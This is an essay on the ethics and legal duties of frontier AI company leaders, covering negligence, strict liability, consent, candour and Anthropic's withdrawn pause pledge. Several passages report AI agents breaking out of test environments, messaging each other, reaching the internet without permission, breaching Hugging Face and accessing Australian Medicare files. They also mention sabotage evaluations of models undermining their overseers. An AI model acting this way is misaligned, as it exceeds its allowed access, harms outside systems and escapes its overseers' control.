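The largest harms are still forecasts. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Amodei warned in September that a more capable group of agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation that month, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Inc. Russia reports that he calls these estimates subjective and that no accepted model exists for calculating them. It also reports that other researchers doubt humanity faces destruction soon and worry more about cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation.

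Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect businesses and governments to adopt AI over decades, which would leave time to adapt, and they think AI can help defend computer systems as well as attack them. The July attack, which came later, doesn't refute them, since Hugging Face survived it. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the companies have to gain from their own warnings, since calling a product powerful enough to endanger the world also advertises it.

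The first premise is true even if the sceptics are right about extinction. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's military, did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. People wrote it without help from modern AI. A model that finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems could plausibly help somebody do more damage, though nobody knows how much more or how likely that is.

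### Hand's formula

American law has a simple test for how much care a danger requires. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour while a tug's crew was moving other vessels, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore, and the court had to decide whether his absence made the owner partly to blame for the loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

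The same calculation applies to the earlier example of a risky release, again with invented figures. The model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would cost outsiders $2 trillion. Suppose that three more months of testing and repair would cost the company $4 billion and lower the chance to 0.2%. The delay would avoid $16 billion in expected harm (0.8% of $2 trillion), so skipping it would be negligent. A further three months would cost $5 billion but lower the chance only to 0.1%, avoiding another $2 billion in expected harm, so the company could reasonably stop after the first delay. If the worst possible outcome were a loss of $50 million, the first delay would avoid only $400,000 in expected harm, and nobody would expect the company to spend $4 billion on it.

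The formula therefore supports the second premise, but the threat of a lawsuit would not make this company take the care the formula requires. The company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, so its expected legal bill for skipping the first delay is still only $1 billion, while waiting costs $4 billion. A chief executive who considered only the company's money would release the model without waiting, even if she were certain that a court would find her negligent after an attack. She would wait only if she also cared about people outside the company or if somebody else stopped her from releasing it.

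The result also depends on a probability that nobody has measured. The $4 billion delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the chief executive persuaded her board that the chance was only 0.1% to begin with, the delay would look like a waste of money. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's own internal risk assessments as evidence of *P* and *L* in court. That might help if the assessments were accurate, but a company that expected them to be used at trial would have a reason not to produce any.

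### Liability without fault

Suppose the company does wait three months, and the attack happens anyway. The victims could not recover damages for negligence, because the company took reasonable care. For some activities, American courts instead apply strict liability, under which whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which stay dangerous even when everybody takes proper precautions. He thinks advanced AI should be treated the same way, and that courts would then no longer have to decipher the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

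When strict liability is at issue, lawyers usually start from six factors in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Mondaq lists them as a high risk of harm, the likelihood that the harm will be great, the inability to eliminate the risk, how uncommon the activity is, how inappropriate it is to its surroundings, and its value to the community. Judges weigh the factors together, so a case needn't satisfy all six. Frontier AI fits some of them well. Training such models is uncommon, since very few companies do it, although hundreds of millions of people use the products. AI's value to the community counts against strict liability.

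The July attack, which Porcaro calls a "perfect example", is a poor example of a risk that care could not have removed. OpenAI later found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, ordinary negligence law may be enough, because the company had a precaution available and did not apply it to these tests.

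*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model and proposes strict liability for the most serious AI accidents, with a cap on what developers pay so that insurers can cover them. Even without a cap, strict liability can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. After the three-month delay, the company in the example would expect to pay 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million, while outsiders would still bear an expected loss of $4 billion. Strict liability does rule out "we were careful" as an excuse, as a higher standard might. But it determines who pays for an accident, and an honest, prudent leader may have to pay as much as a reckless one.

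### Imposing risk on other people

Hand's formula adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. In the example, the company's owners gain $6 billion from the delayed release, and the public bears the $4 billion in expected harm. Someone who cares only about the total would approve of this.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this leaves out most of what matters morally. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the position that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people. Without exceptions, this right would rule out driving, so he allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition because the people drivers endanger also use the roads and receive goods delivered by road. Hospital patients might accept some risk from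 AI on the same terms, if it led to better treatment for them. They would have no such reason to accept a risk that mainly benefited stockholders, whether or not anyone had asked them.

Contractualists reach a similar view with a different argument. They follow T. M. Scanlon, who held in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if anybody could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. This seems to forbid too much, including air travel. If enough planes fly over a town, one will eventually kill somebody on the ground, and that person's objection looks far stronger than any passenger's wish for a shorter journey. Johann Frick replies in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should judge a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Someone with a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane and a good chance of benefiting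 from air travel has no strong reason to reject a policy that allows it.

Frick's approach works well for planes but has trouble with catastrophes. One policy might give each of 8 billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, while another carries a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies together. Each person's prospects are the same under both, so judging the policies one person at a time gives no reason to prefer either. Yet the first would kill about 8,000 people, and the second could end human history. The size of a possible disaster must therefore be a reason for care in addition to what a leader owes each person. Hand's formula includes that reason, at least when somebody can quantify the loss, and Hansson and the contractualists explain why a large profit for the company doesn't cancel it.

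### Character or procedure

OpenAI's rules illustrate the third premise. Its *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group of the company's leaders recommends which safeguards to require, but somebody still has to decide what is sufficient for a model unlike any before it. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met this standard, it accurately presented its conclusion as a judgement, writing that "we believe" the safeguards were enough.

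The law does not fill this gap. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts rely heavily on industry standards and established practice when they judge care. Because so few companies build this kind of AI, the leaders whose conduct is in question also set the practice they would be judged against. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Hand held that a whole industry can be careless and that following its custom is no defence, but courts can only make such a ruling after an accident.

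Still, the July attack is better evidence for improving procedures than for choosing leaders of better character. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By the company's account, a team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for escalating concerns, which do not require an unusually virtuous chief executive. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

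However, somebody has to pay for these procedures and follow them when they are expensive. In November Anthropic chose to delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called this delay "very substantial" for an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader who cared less about safety could have started on time and called the existing safeguards sufficient.

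The leader also influences the numbers a procedure depends on. If the chief executive in the example were determined to launch, she could press her safety team to write 0.1% instead of 1% and still follow every step of the company's process. Good procedures make this harder, for instance by having the team report directly to the board, but the chief executive often designs the procedures.

So greater care requires both, but only a narrow kind of good character. These leaders need to be honest about what the tests found and prudent enough to accept a costly delay when the danger warrants it. The argument gives no reason to examine their marriages or to prefer warm people to cold ones, since a charming leader who is too optimistic about his product could be more dangerous than an unpleasant one who reads the test results.

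### Nuclear power, aviation and drugs

Other dangerous industries have much stricter rules, but they still need executives to be honest. In 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio persuaded regulators to let it postpone an inspection. Workers later discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of steel. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulators, and paid $28 million. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people, although a jury later acquitted one of the pilots. The American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, a generic drug maker, pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included making false statements to the drug regulator.

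In all three industries, though, the rules leave less to leaders' judgment than they do in AI. Aviation regulators can draw on the records of millions of flights. Drug companies must test a new medicine on patients and win approval before they sell it. Nuclear plants need a licence, and engineers have studied for decades how reactors fail. An American AI company needs no general government approval before it releases a model. On November 30 Amodei was still asking Congress to give the government the power to halt development temporarily. No one has a long record of accidents from which to estimate the danger of the next model, either.

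The argument therefore applies to anyone, in any industry, whose work could do enormous harm and whose decisions the rules don't yet control. It covers the head of a private laboratory that modifies dangerous viruses, but not a company that uses AI to sort holiday photographs. Frontier AI developers currently belong near the top of this group because they could do great harm and have unusually wide discretion. The case for a special standard would weaken if regulators learned to test models as reliably as they test aircraft.

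### Whether any private person should do this work

Some critics accept that the danger is enormous and conclude that better leaders are irrelevant. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court, asking it to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups, whose allegations are unproven, argue that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Phil Aroneanu, who directs one of the groups, said in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) that the public should have a say in AI's future, which should not be left to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech CEOs".

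The critics also have a point about well-meaning leaders, since someone can believe that Anthropic's leaders are sincere and still think that nobody should take such risks with other people's lives on their own authority. Anthropic talks about safety more than most of its rivals, yet *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 signatories of a public statement accused the company of recklessness just before it sold shares to the public. Hendrycks's own organisation led the statement, so he is not a neutral source.

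One reply is that handing the work to governments would change who holds the discretion without removing it. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, and its reactor designers learned from a test in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. They did not make sure the plant's operators understood this before the disaster in 1986. Public officials in charge of frontier AI would need to be at least as honest and prudent as private executives. The other reply is that these companies already exist. Asking their leaders to meet a higher standard doesn't concede that they should have the job, just as demanding that an unelected ruler treat prisoners decently doesn't make him legitimate.

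The objection still has some force. If no achievable standard of care could make the work acceptably safe, the right demand would be that companies stop, and praising a leader's conscience could make that harder to see. The argument from risk can't settle whether this is true of AI, because the answer depends on the same disputed probabilities.

### Whether the benefits offset the risk

Defenders of rapid development answer that AI may cure diseases and make software safer, so delay also leads to deaths. Hand's formula can include these lost benefits in the burden of a precaution, which means that large benefits can reduce the caution a leader owes. Suppose the three-month delay in the example costs the public $10 billion in late cures and unrepaired software, in addition to the company's $4 billion. The total is $14 billion, still less than the $16 billion of harm avoided, so the company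 should wait. If the public's loss were $13 billion, the total would be $17 billion, and the company should release the model sooner.

The benefits of AI outweigh the risks less often than the companies' enthusiasm might suggest. A delay usually only postpones a benefit, whereas deaths from an attack are irreversible. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who bear the risk, which is Hansson's concern. And predictions of benefit and harm rarely get equal scepticism. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict the good outcomes of AI when their lawyers will argue that nobody could have predicted the harm.

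The argument supports honesty and prudence, not maximum caution. A leader who exaggerated the danger and held back a life-saving system for years would also do great harm. If both the benefits and the risks are very large, it matters even more that the person weighing them reports both truthfully.

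## The arguments from power without consent and from asking to be trusted

The argument from risk would apply even if everyone in danger had accepted the risk, much as a surgeon must take great care with a patient who has signed a consent form. Hardly anyone has agreed to the risks of frontier AI, and some critics think this is what really separates its leaders from other executives. Another argument is that these leaders ask the public to trust them, and someone who asks for trust takes on duties that someone who only sells a product may not have.

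### Power that nobody granted

One of the fullest statements of the consent argument is in the comments on a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Duvenaud, Benton and colleagues, 2024) described tests by a team at Anthropic and researchers elsewhere of whether an AI model could undermine the people overseeing it. One reader supposed that the companies must have a workable plan, since so many people would be unlikely to work on safety if they expected to fail. A commenter who calls himself Ben disagreed, and the two argued for more than 40 comments.

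Ben distinguishes power that people grant from power that they don't. He agreed to work for his company, so he agreed that its chief executive could fire him, and customers agree to what they buy. Children never chose the parents who decide what they eat and where they live, so it makes sense to ask whether a parent is using that power well, and to condemn one who starves or beats them. Ben thinks that someone building machines that might kill everyone also has power over people who never agreed to it, with far less excuse than a parent. He says he is proposing "standards for illegitimate power" rather than a standard for chief executives.

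Ben derives a modest duty from this. The leader should debate a serious critic, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, in public at least once about why the company is building potentially dangerous AI and whether it will turn out well. Ben regards this as basic respect towards the people whose lives the leader is risking.

As he puts it, the duty falls on leaders who believe their machines could kill everyone. That would reward leaders for not thinking about the danger, so the duty should depend on the evidence available to them, whatever they conclude from it.

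### Who has agreed to what

Employees have the most choice. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", which means leaving a failing institution, and "voice", which means trying to change it from within. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, chose exit in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Customers can also exit, by cancelling a subscription. A hospital patient whose records an AI agent could destroy can't exit, because refusing to use AI doesn't protect her. Nothing obliges the company to listen to her either.

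The hundreds of millions of people who use these products accepted the companies' terms for their own accounts, but they couldn't have agreed to risks on their neighbours' behalf. The argument that people consent tacitly by living under laws that allow companies to develop AI resembles one about obeying governments, which David Hume answered in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

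*Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. He may well be right that some harm is worth accepting, as it is with cars. But asking people to accept harm means little if they have no way to refuse.

The consent premise is therefore true, but it distinguishes AI from ordinary business less clearly than Ben suggests. He describes ordinary business as a market in which every trade is voluntary, but a factory's neighbours never agreed to breathe its smoke. When the smoke is tolerable, it is because the neighbours can sue and can vote for representatives who limit it. They don't each have to consent if they have some control. Under current American law, people endangered by frontier AI have much less control than those neighbours.

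### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit bases his theory of freedom on this idea of control. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Pettit argues that the slave is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave still has to hope that the master stays in a good mood. For Pettit, power stops being domination when the people subject to it can contest how it is used and force those who hold it to take their interests into account.

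On this view, the chief executive of an AI company could dominate people she never harms. If Cole, the invented executive who was honest but gambled with other people's safety, had decided against the release, the patients would have been safe, but their safety would still have depended on what she happened to decide.

The theory doesn't fit this case perfectly, because Pettit treats interference as more or less intentional, and Cole doesn't intend criminals to use her model to shut down a hospital. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm address this gap in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), arguing that putting people at risk can itself dominate them. This seems right when someone takes the risk deliberately, even though they don't intend the resulting accident. The patients can complain that Cole decided how much risk they would face and that they had no way to challenge her.

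Many duties of public office are meant to prevent this kind of power. British ministers have to answer questions in Parliament, and the Ministerial Code expects ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer to resign. Officials in many countries must give reasons for their decisions and keep records that courts can inspect. These duties give other people a way to resist an official who turns out to be neither kind nor wise.

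By this measure, the debate Ben asks for is a weak remedy, because it gives the people at risk no power to stop anything. The other commenter points out that after a debate the chief executives "could just go right back to doing what they were doing". Ben partly accepts this, since he says other forms of accountability, including criminal penalties, would also satisfy him. A debate might still expose a bad argument, and it would put the leader's reasons on record for a board or legislature to use later.

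### Whether a delegate can answer

The other commenter sees no need for the chief executive to appear in person, because chief executives rarely take part in technical debates and the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers have replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known critics of AI development, and Anthropic has chosen someone who had long discussed AI risk on LessWrong to lead the testing of its safety plans.

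Ben compares this to two peasants whose king lets his guards beat people. One says that the king should answer for himself, and the other says that he knows a man in the next pub who thinks the king is making good choices. Ben's opponent replies with a different king, who wants to vaccinate everyone. A council of thinkers predicts that the vaccine will kill people, and other thinkers show that the council is mistaken. The opponent argues that the king would add nothing by coming out to say that he agrees with his defenders.

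The vaccine story is convincing about whether the vaccine works, because that depends on evidence that anyone competent can present, but it is much less convincing about the king's own choices. His defenders can't say what death rate he would have accepted or whether he will stop if people start dying, unless he has authorised them to make commitments on his behalf. The British civil service deals with this problem by having officials who give evidence to a parliamentary committee speak on behalf of their ministers, who remain accountable for what the officials say.

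So a delegate is enough for technical questions, and can be enough for the others if the answers bind the leader. Ben says that DeepMind's reply to Yudkowsky did not meet this condition, because the people who wrote it said they weren't representing the company's leadership. Although they could show that a criticism was wrong, they couldn't promise that Google would act on a valid one. Cole's head of safety could explain the company's tests better than she can, but only Cole, or someone speaking with her authority, can tell the public what chance of disaster would make her cancel a launch, and who could force her to cancel it if she refused.

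The other commenter also argues that chief executives are already accountable, since an AI catastrophe would kill them and their families along with everyone else. Ben replies that people rationalise more when the stakes are high, especially if their fame and money depend on continuing. He points to politicians whose pandemic policies, in his view, made life worse for their own families as well as everyone else's. The other commenter doubts that thousands of employees could fool themselves so badly, and thinks most of them sincerely expect AI to turn out well.

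Neither of them can show what other people privately believe. But even if every leader were clear-headed, sharing the danger with everyone else would be a poor safeguard. A founder might accept a 2% chance of dying in return for a 98% chance of enormous wealth and a place in history. Someone who would gain only cheaper software could reasonably refuse the same odds. And in a smaller disaster, such as an attack that shut down hospitals in another country, the leaders would be in almost no danger themselves.

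### Whether the cure is public control

Pettit's theory poses a problem for anyone who wants AI leaders to meet a higher ethical standard. In his view, even a kindly master is objectionable because he has power over others as their master, and making him kinder does not change that. The remedy would be to put the power under public control, and a campaign for more ethical chief executives could even delay that by making the present arrangement more comfortable.

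Higdon similarly argues in *The CEO and the Spy*, which discusses unproven allegations against Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that leaving AI to commercial companies shields decisions of military and national importance from democratic oversight. Sam Altman, himself an AI executive, has raised a related worry. He told the podcaster David Senra in August that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI while nobody else had a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. Ben also wants systems of power that don't depend on the powerful being good.

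The objection is right that public control would end the domination. But public control would depend on the leaders' conduct, because a regulator learns much of what it knows about an unreleased model from the company that built it, and a legislature can't regulate a danger that the companies have kept secret.

Public control also stops at national borders. An American regulator would answer to American voters, and people in Kenya or Australia couldn't dismiss it any more than they can dismiss Altman. International agreements might eventually give them some influence. Until then, a company's leader is making decisions for billions of people who aren't represented by any regulator with power over the company.

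The objection does change what the higher standard requires. If the problem is domination, a leader's kindness matters less than whether she helps other people gain control. She should tell legislators what her tests found, accept refusals from anyone entitled to give them, and not use the company's money and influence to keep regulators ignorant or weak.

A leader can still oppose a proposed law for honest reasons, such as that it is badly written and could protect the largest companies from new competitors. But she should then say what form of outside control she would accept. On September 15, 2026, Huang told a conference in San Francisco, "We don't need new laws or regulations", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid'*. He suggested that leaders who lose confidence in a product should hold it back, but this leaves the decision with the person whose power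 is in question. Zuckerberg argued the same day that laboratories have a strong incentive to prevent harm because they would be liable for it. Liability gives them an incentive only up to the amount the company can pay.

### An appeal for trust

At the same conference, which the software company Salesforce hosts every year, Altman said, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing," because it was right and because "we feel the magnitude of this". He also said that the world was "right to be afraid" of AI. He was confident that the industry would keep safety well ahead of what its models could do, and said that it would "slow down or stop" if it couldn't. The BBC reported his remarks, according to the Hungarian news site 444, and MyJoyOnline appears to reprint the BBC's article.

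The two statements are consistent, since people often trust a surgeon while fearing the operation. But the reason Altman gave for trust was the companies' intentions, which are the hardest thing for an outsider to check. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who examined public trust in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, has long argued that more trust is a poor goal in itself, and that it is better to trust people who deserve it and distrust those who don't. That requires evidence of whether they are honest, competent and reliable.

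The insurance case *Carter v Boehm* (1766) shows how a duty of candour can arise when only one side has the evidence. The governor of Fort Marlborough, a British trading post in Sumatra, had insured the fort against capture by a foreign enemy. The French took it, and the insurer refused to pay, arguing that the governor had not revealed how weak the fort was. Lord Mansfield explained that the buyer of insurance usually has the facts needed to calculate the risk. The insurer has to trust what he is told, so the buyer must not withhold what he privately knows.

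The head of an AI developer is in a similar position. She has test results, records of near misses and her staff's objections, while the public has whatever she decides to publish. A standard modelled on this rule would require her to volunteer facts that would change a reasonable person's view of the danger.

Mansfield nevertheless ruled for the governor, partly because the insurer could have found out or asked about much of what he later complained about. A duty of candour therefore doesn't require a company to publish everything it knows. Instructions for attacking a hospital's computers, for instance, should stay secret. The duty is strongest where outsiders couldn't have known there was anything to ask about.

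Former employees can sometimes fill the gap, if they are free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents put departing staff at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they wouldn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman admitted that the provision existed, denied having known about it, and said the company had never taken anyone's shares under it. OpenAI then dropped the provision. Some former colleagues, under oath, have also questioned Altman's honesty, but the argument for candour would apply even if nobody had.

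The public was sceptical of the companies before any of the incidents of 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and reported in April 2025 that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a separate sample of about 1,000 AI experts, 55% said the same. The question was about companies, so it does not measure trust in particular leaders. The public also doubted the government, with 62% having little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively.

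Altman owes the public something extra even though most people never gave him the trust he asked for. Governments and business customers act on what the companies tell them, whatever the polls show, and the public is exposed to the danger whether or not it trusts the companies.

A more troubling consequence is that a leader who promises a great deal would owe more than one who promises nothing. If critics punish only broken promises, companies are safest making none. The duty of candour should therefore rest mainly on the fact that leaders know things outsiders don't, which is equally true at a company that has never asked for anyone's trust. Asking for trust or making promises can add to that duty.

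### The more responsible builder

Several frontier AI developers began with the claim that someone more careful should build the technology. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. In the LessWrong exchange, Ben argues that OpenAI and Anthropic instead created a race by adding major competitors to DeepMind.

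A company can be more careful than its rival and still add to the total risk. Suppose a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, its rival's has a 3% chance, and the two risks are independent. If both companies release their models, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 4%. If the careful company closes, the chance is 3%. The careful company therefore lowers the total only if its presence reduces the rival's risk to about 2% or less. It might do this by publishing safety methods that the rival adopts, or by persuading legislators to set rules for both. But its presence might also frighten the rival into hurrying, which could raise the rival's risk.

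A leader who justifies the company's existence this way is therefore making a claim about its effect on other companies, which is much harder to prove than that its own tests are thorough. She should be able to point to a practice that rivals adopted because of her company. She should also say in advance what would persuade her that the strategy had failed, because otherwise the same argument could justify continuing under any circumstances.

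### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made such a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and committed the company to pause training if its models were advancing faster than it could put those safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge to pause. It would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

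Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer might not help if the others carried on, since the least careful companies would then set the pace. It also said that tests were too imprecise to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argues that if one person deliberately assures another that he will do something, knowing that the other wants this assurance, he must do it unless the other releases him or he has some special justification. Warning the other in advance that he has changed his mind is not enough. But nobody can release a company from a pledge to the public. A customer can renegotiate a contract, while the people a pause was meant to protect had no one to negotiate for them.

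This doesn't mean a company must keep a harmful promise forever. If pausing would make a catastrophe more likely, keeping a pledge to pause would hurt the people it was meant to protect. A company can legitimately change its pledge if it has a reason the original didn't take into account and announces the change before the pledge becomes inconvenient. It should also admit that the new commitment is weaker and have the change approved by someone who doesn't profit from it.

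Anthropic did part of this. It published the new policy and its reasons, and it had never presented the old one as permanent. In the 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capabilities without them, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and argued for regulation. Anyone who read the full document would have known that the pledge had limits.

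The reasons are less satisfactory, because Anthropic had always expected competition. Its case for existing assumed that others would build the technology anyway. One reply in the LessWrong comments had already described the likely crisis, in which a company would need very expensive precautions to be confident in a model while its competitors were about to release something similar. A promise to pause that excluded this situation would exclude the one in which people most needed it. Anthropic also benefited commercially from the change, which is a reason to want an outside judge.

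So the new policy may be wiser than the old one, and Anthropic was open about replacing it, but the company had given an assurance that it was in no position to give. It later behaved better than the new policy required. The delay it chose in November shows that a company can slow down without a pledge, though outsiders could not have counted on the delay.

Altman's "slow down or stop" is a looser version of the promise that Anthropic withdrew. *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also held that a company's commitment to safety should not depend on what its rivals do. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its work later in September, which counts in Altman's favour.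 Still, a leader who gives an unconditional assurance on stage should make sure that the company's rules contain it, and should say who decides when safety is no longer far enough ahead.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted more than either company's word. LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists* reported that he called for an industry-wide safety framework so that Americans could have confidence in what the industry builds. Umoh notes that the limits Amodei proposed that month also depended on the industry acting together. If they are right that no company can keep a costly promise alone, a leader who makes one should say that keeping it depends on other companies.

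### The Medicare files

Candour covers what has already gone wrong, as well as what a company promises to do. An OpenAI agent gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until months later. Both arguments apply directly to this case, because Australians had no say in how an American company ran its agents, and their government could not ask about an intrusion it didn't know had happened.

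How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends on when people there knew. If nobody noticed for most of that time, the main failure was in monitoring, and the leaders are responsible for the system they built to detect such things and report them upward. If staff knew early but the news didn't reach the leaders, the failure resembles the one before the July attack. If the leaders knew and waited, they failed to be candid. These failures call for very different penalties, so a company that wants outsiders to judge it fairly should publish the date each level of management learned what had happened.

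An investigation takes time, and a hasty report may be wrong. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already allows for this. It generally gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a serious breach of personal data to tell the regulator, and lets it supply details later. But such rules mainly address organisations whose own data has leaked. If a company's AI agent breaks into a health service's systems, the health service can't report the intrusion unless it notices, and the company may be the only one that knows.

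OpenAI could reasonably have kept the matter from the public for a while, to avoid advertising a weakness that criminals might exploit. That concern would not have justified keeping it from the Australian government, which needed to know about the weakness to repair it.

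## The objection that safety should not depend on character

In the Medicare case, Australian officials depended on OpenAI's leaders to tell them about the intrusion. A duty of candour would make leaders more likely to speak up. Many critics of the industry would rather have a system in which officials find out even if leaders say nothing, and they think focusing on the ethics of chief executives distracts from building one.

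In *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, Freese (2026) argues that AI safety should not rest on executives' good intentions, just as protection from salmonella does not rest on how strongly food executives feel about it. Responsible chief executives leave, cautious founders change their minds, and investors' demands change. Rules, independent oversight and liability should keep working when that happens. She calls relying on the virtue of a few executives "faith" rather than a safety system.

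Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five leading American developers has a 90% chance of having a trustworthy leader, independently of the others. The chance that all five are trustworthy is only 59%. If every company then replaces its leader once, with the same odds, the chance that all ten are trustworthy is 35%. So if one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, even a very good way of choosing leaders would leave a large risk.

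Madison applied this idea to government in 1788, when he defended the separation of powers in the proposed American constitution in *The Federalist 51*. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and since officials would not be angels either, they had to be able to control one another. Each branch needed the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. Madison thought people used rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives" in private affairs as well as public ones, so the principle extends easily to companies.

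The objection can mean that character is too changeable to test, that competitive pressure overrides it, or that a strict standard would keep the best people out. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others, so each needs its own answer.

### Whether character is stable enough to test

A test of character is useful only if people behave fairly consistently. Situationists, who draw on experiments in social psychology, doubt that they do. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, argues that people behave differently more because of their circumstances than because of their personalities. He sees little evidence for robust traits, such as honesty that survives many kinds of pressure, and thinks the same person often has both good and bad dispositions. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further, arguing that everyday judgements of character have no basis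 because people habitually mistake the effects of a situation for signs of character.

One of the experiments that Doris relies on took place at Princeton in December 1970. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked 40 students at a theological seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. An assistant had told some students that they were late, some to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who were late.

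Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim after two religious officials have passed him by. Of these students, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those with a different topic, but the experiment was so small that the difference could have been chance. Several students who were going to speak about the parable stepped over the man on their way to give the talk. Students' answers to questionnaires about their religious motives did not predict who would stop.

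The experiment is weaker evidence against character than it first appears. Judging from the percentages, only eight students had time to spare, and five of them helped. The correlation between hurry and helping had a magnitude of 0.37, so hurry accounted for about 14% of the variation in who helped. Unmeasured traits, such as kindness, could account for some of the rest. Darley and Batson point out that the late students were hurrying because somebody was waiting for them, so conflicting duties may explain their behaviour better than callousness does.

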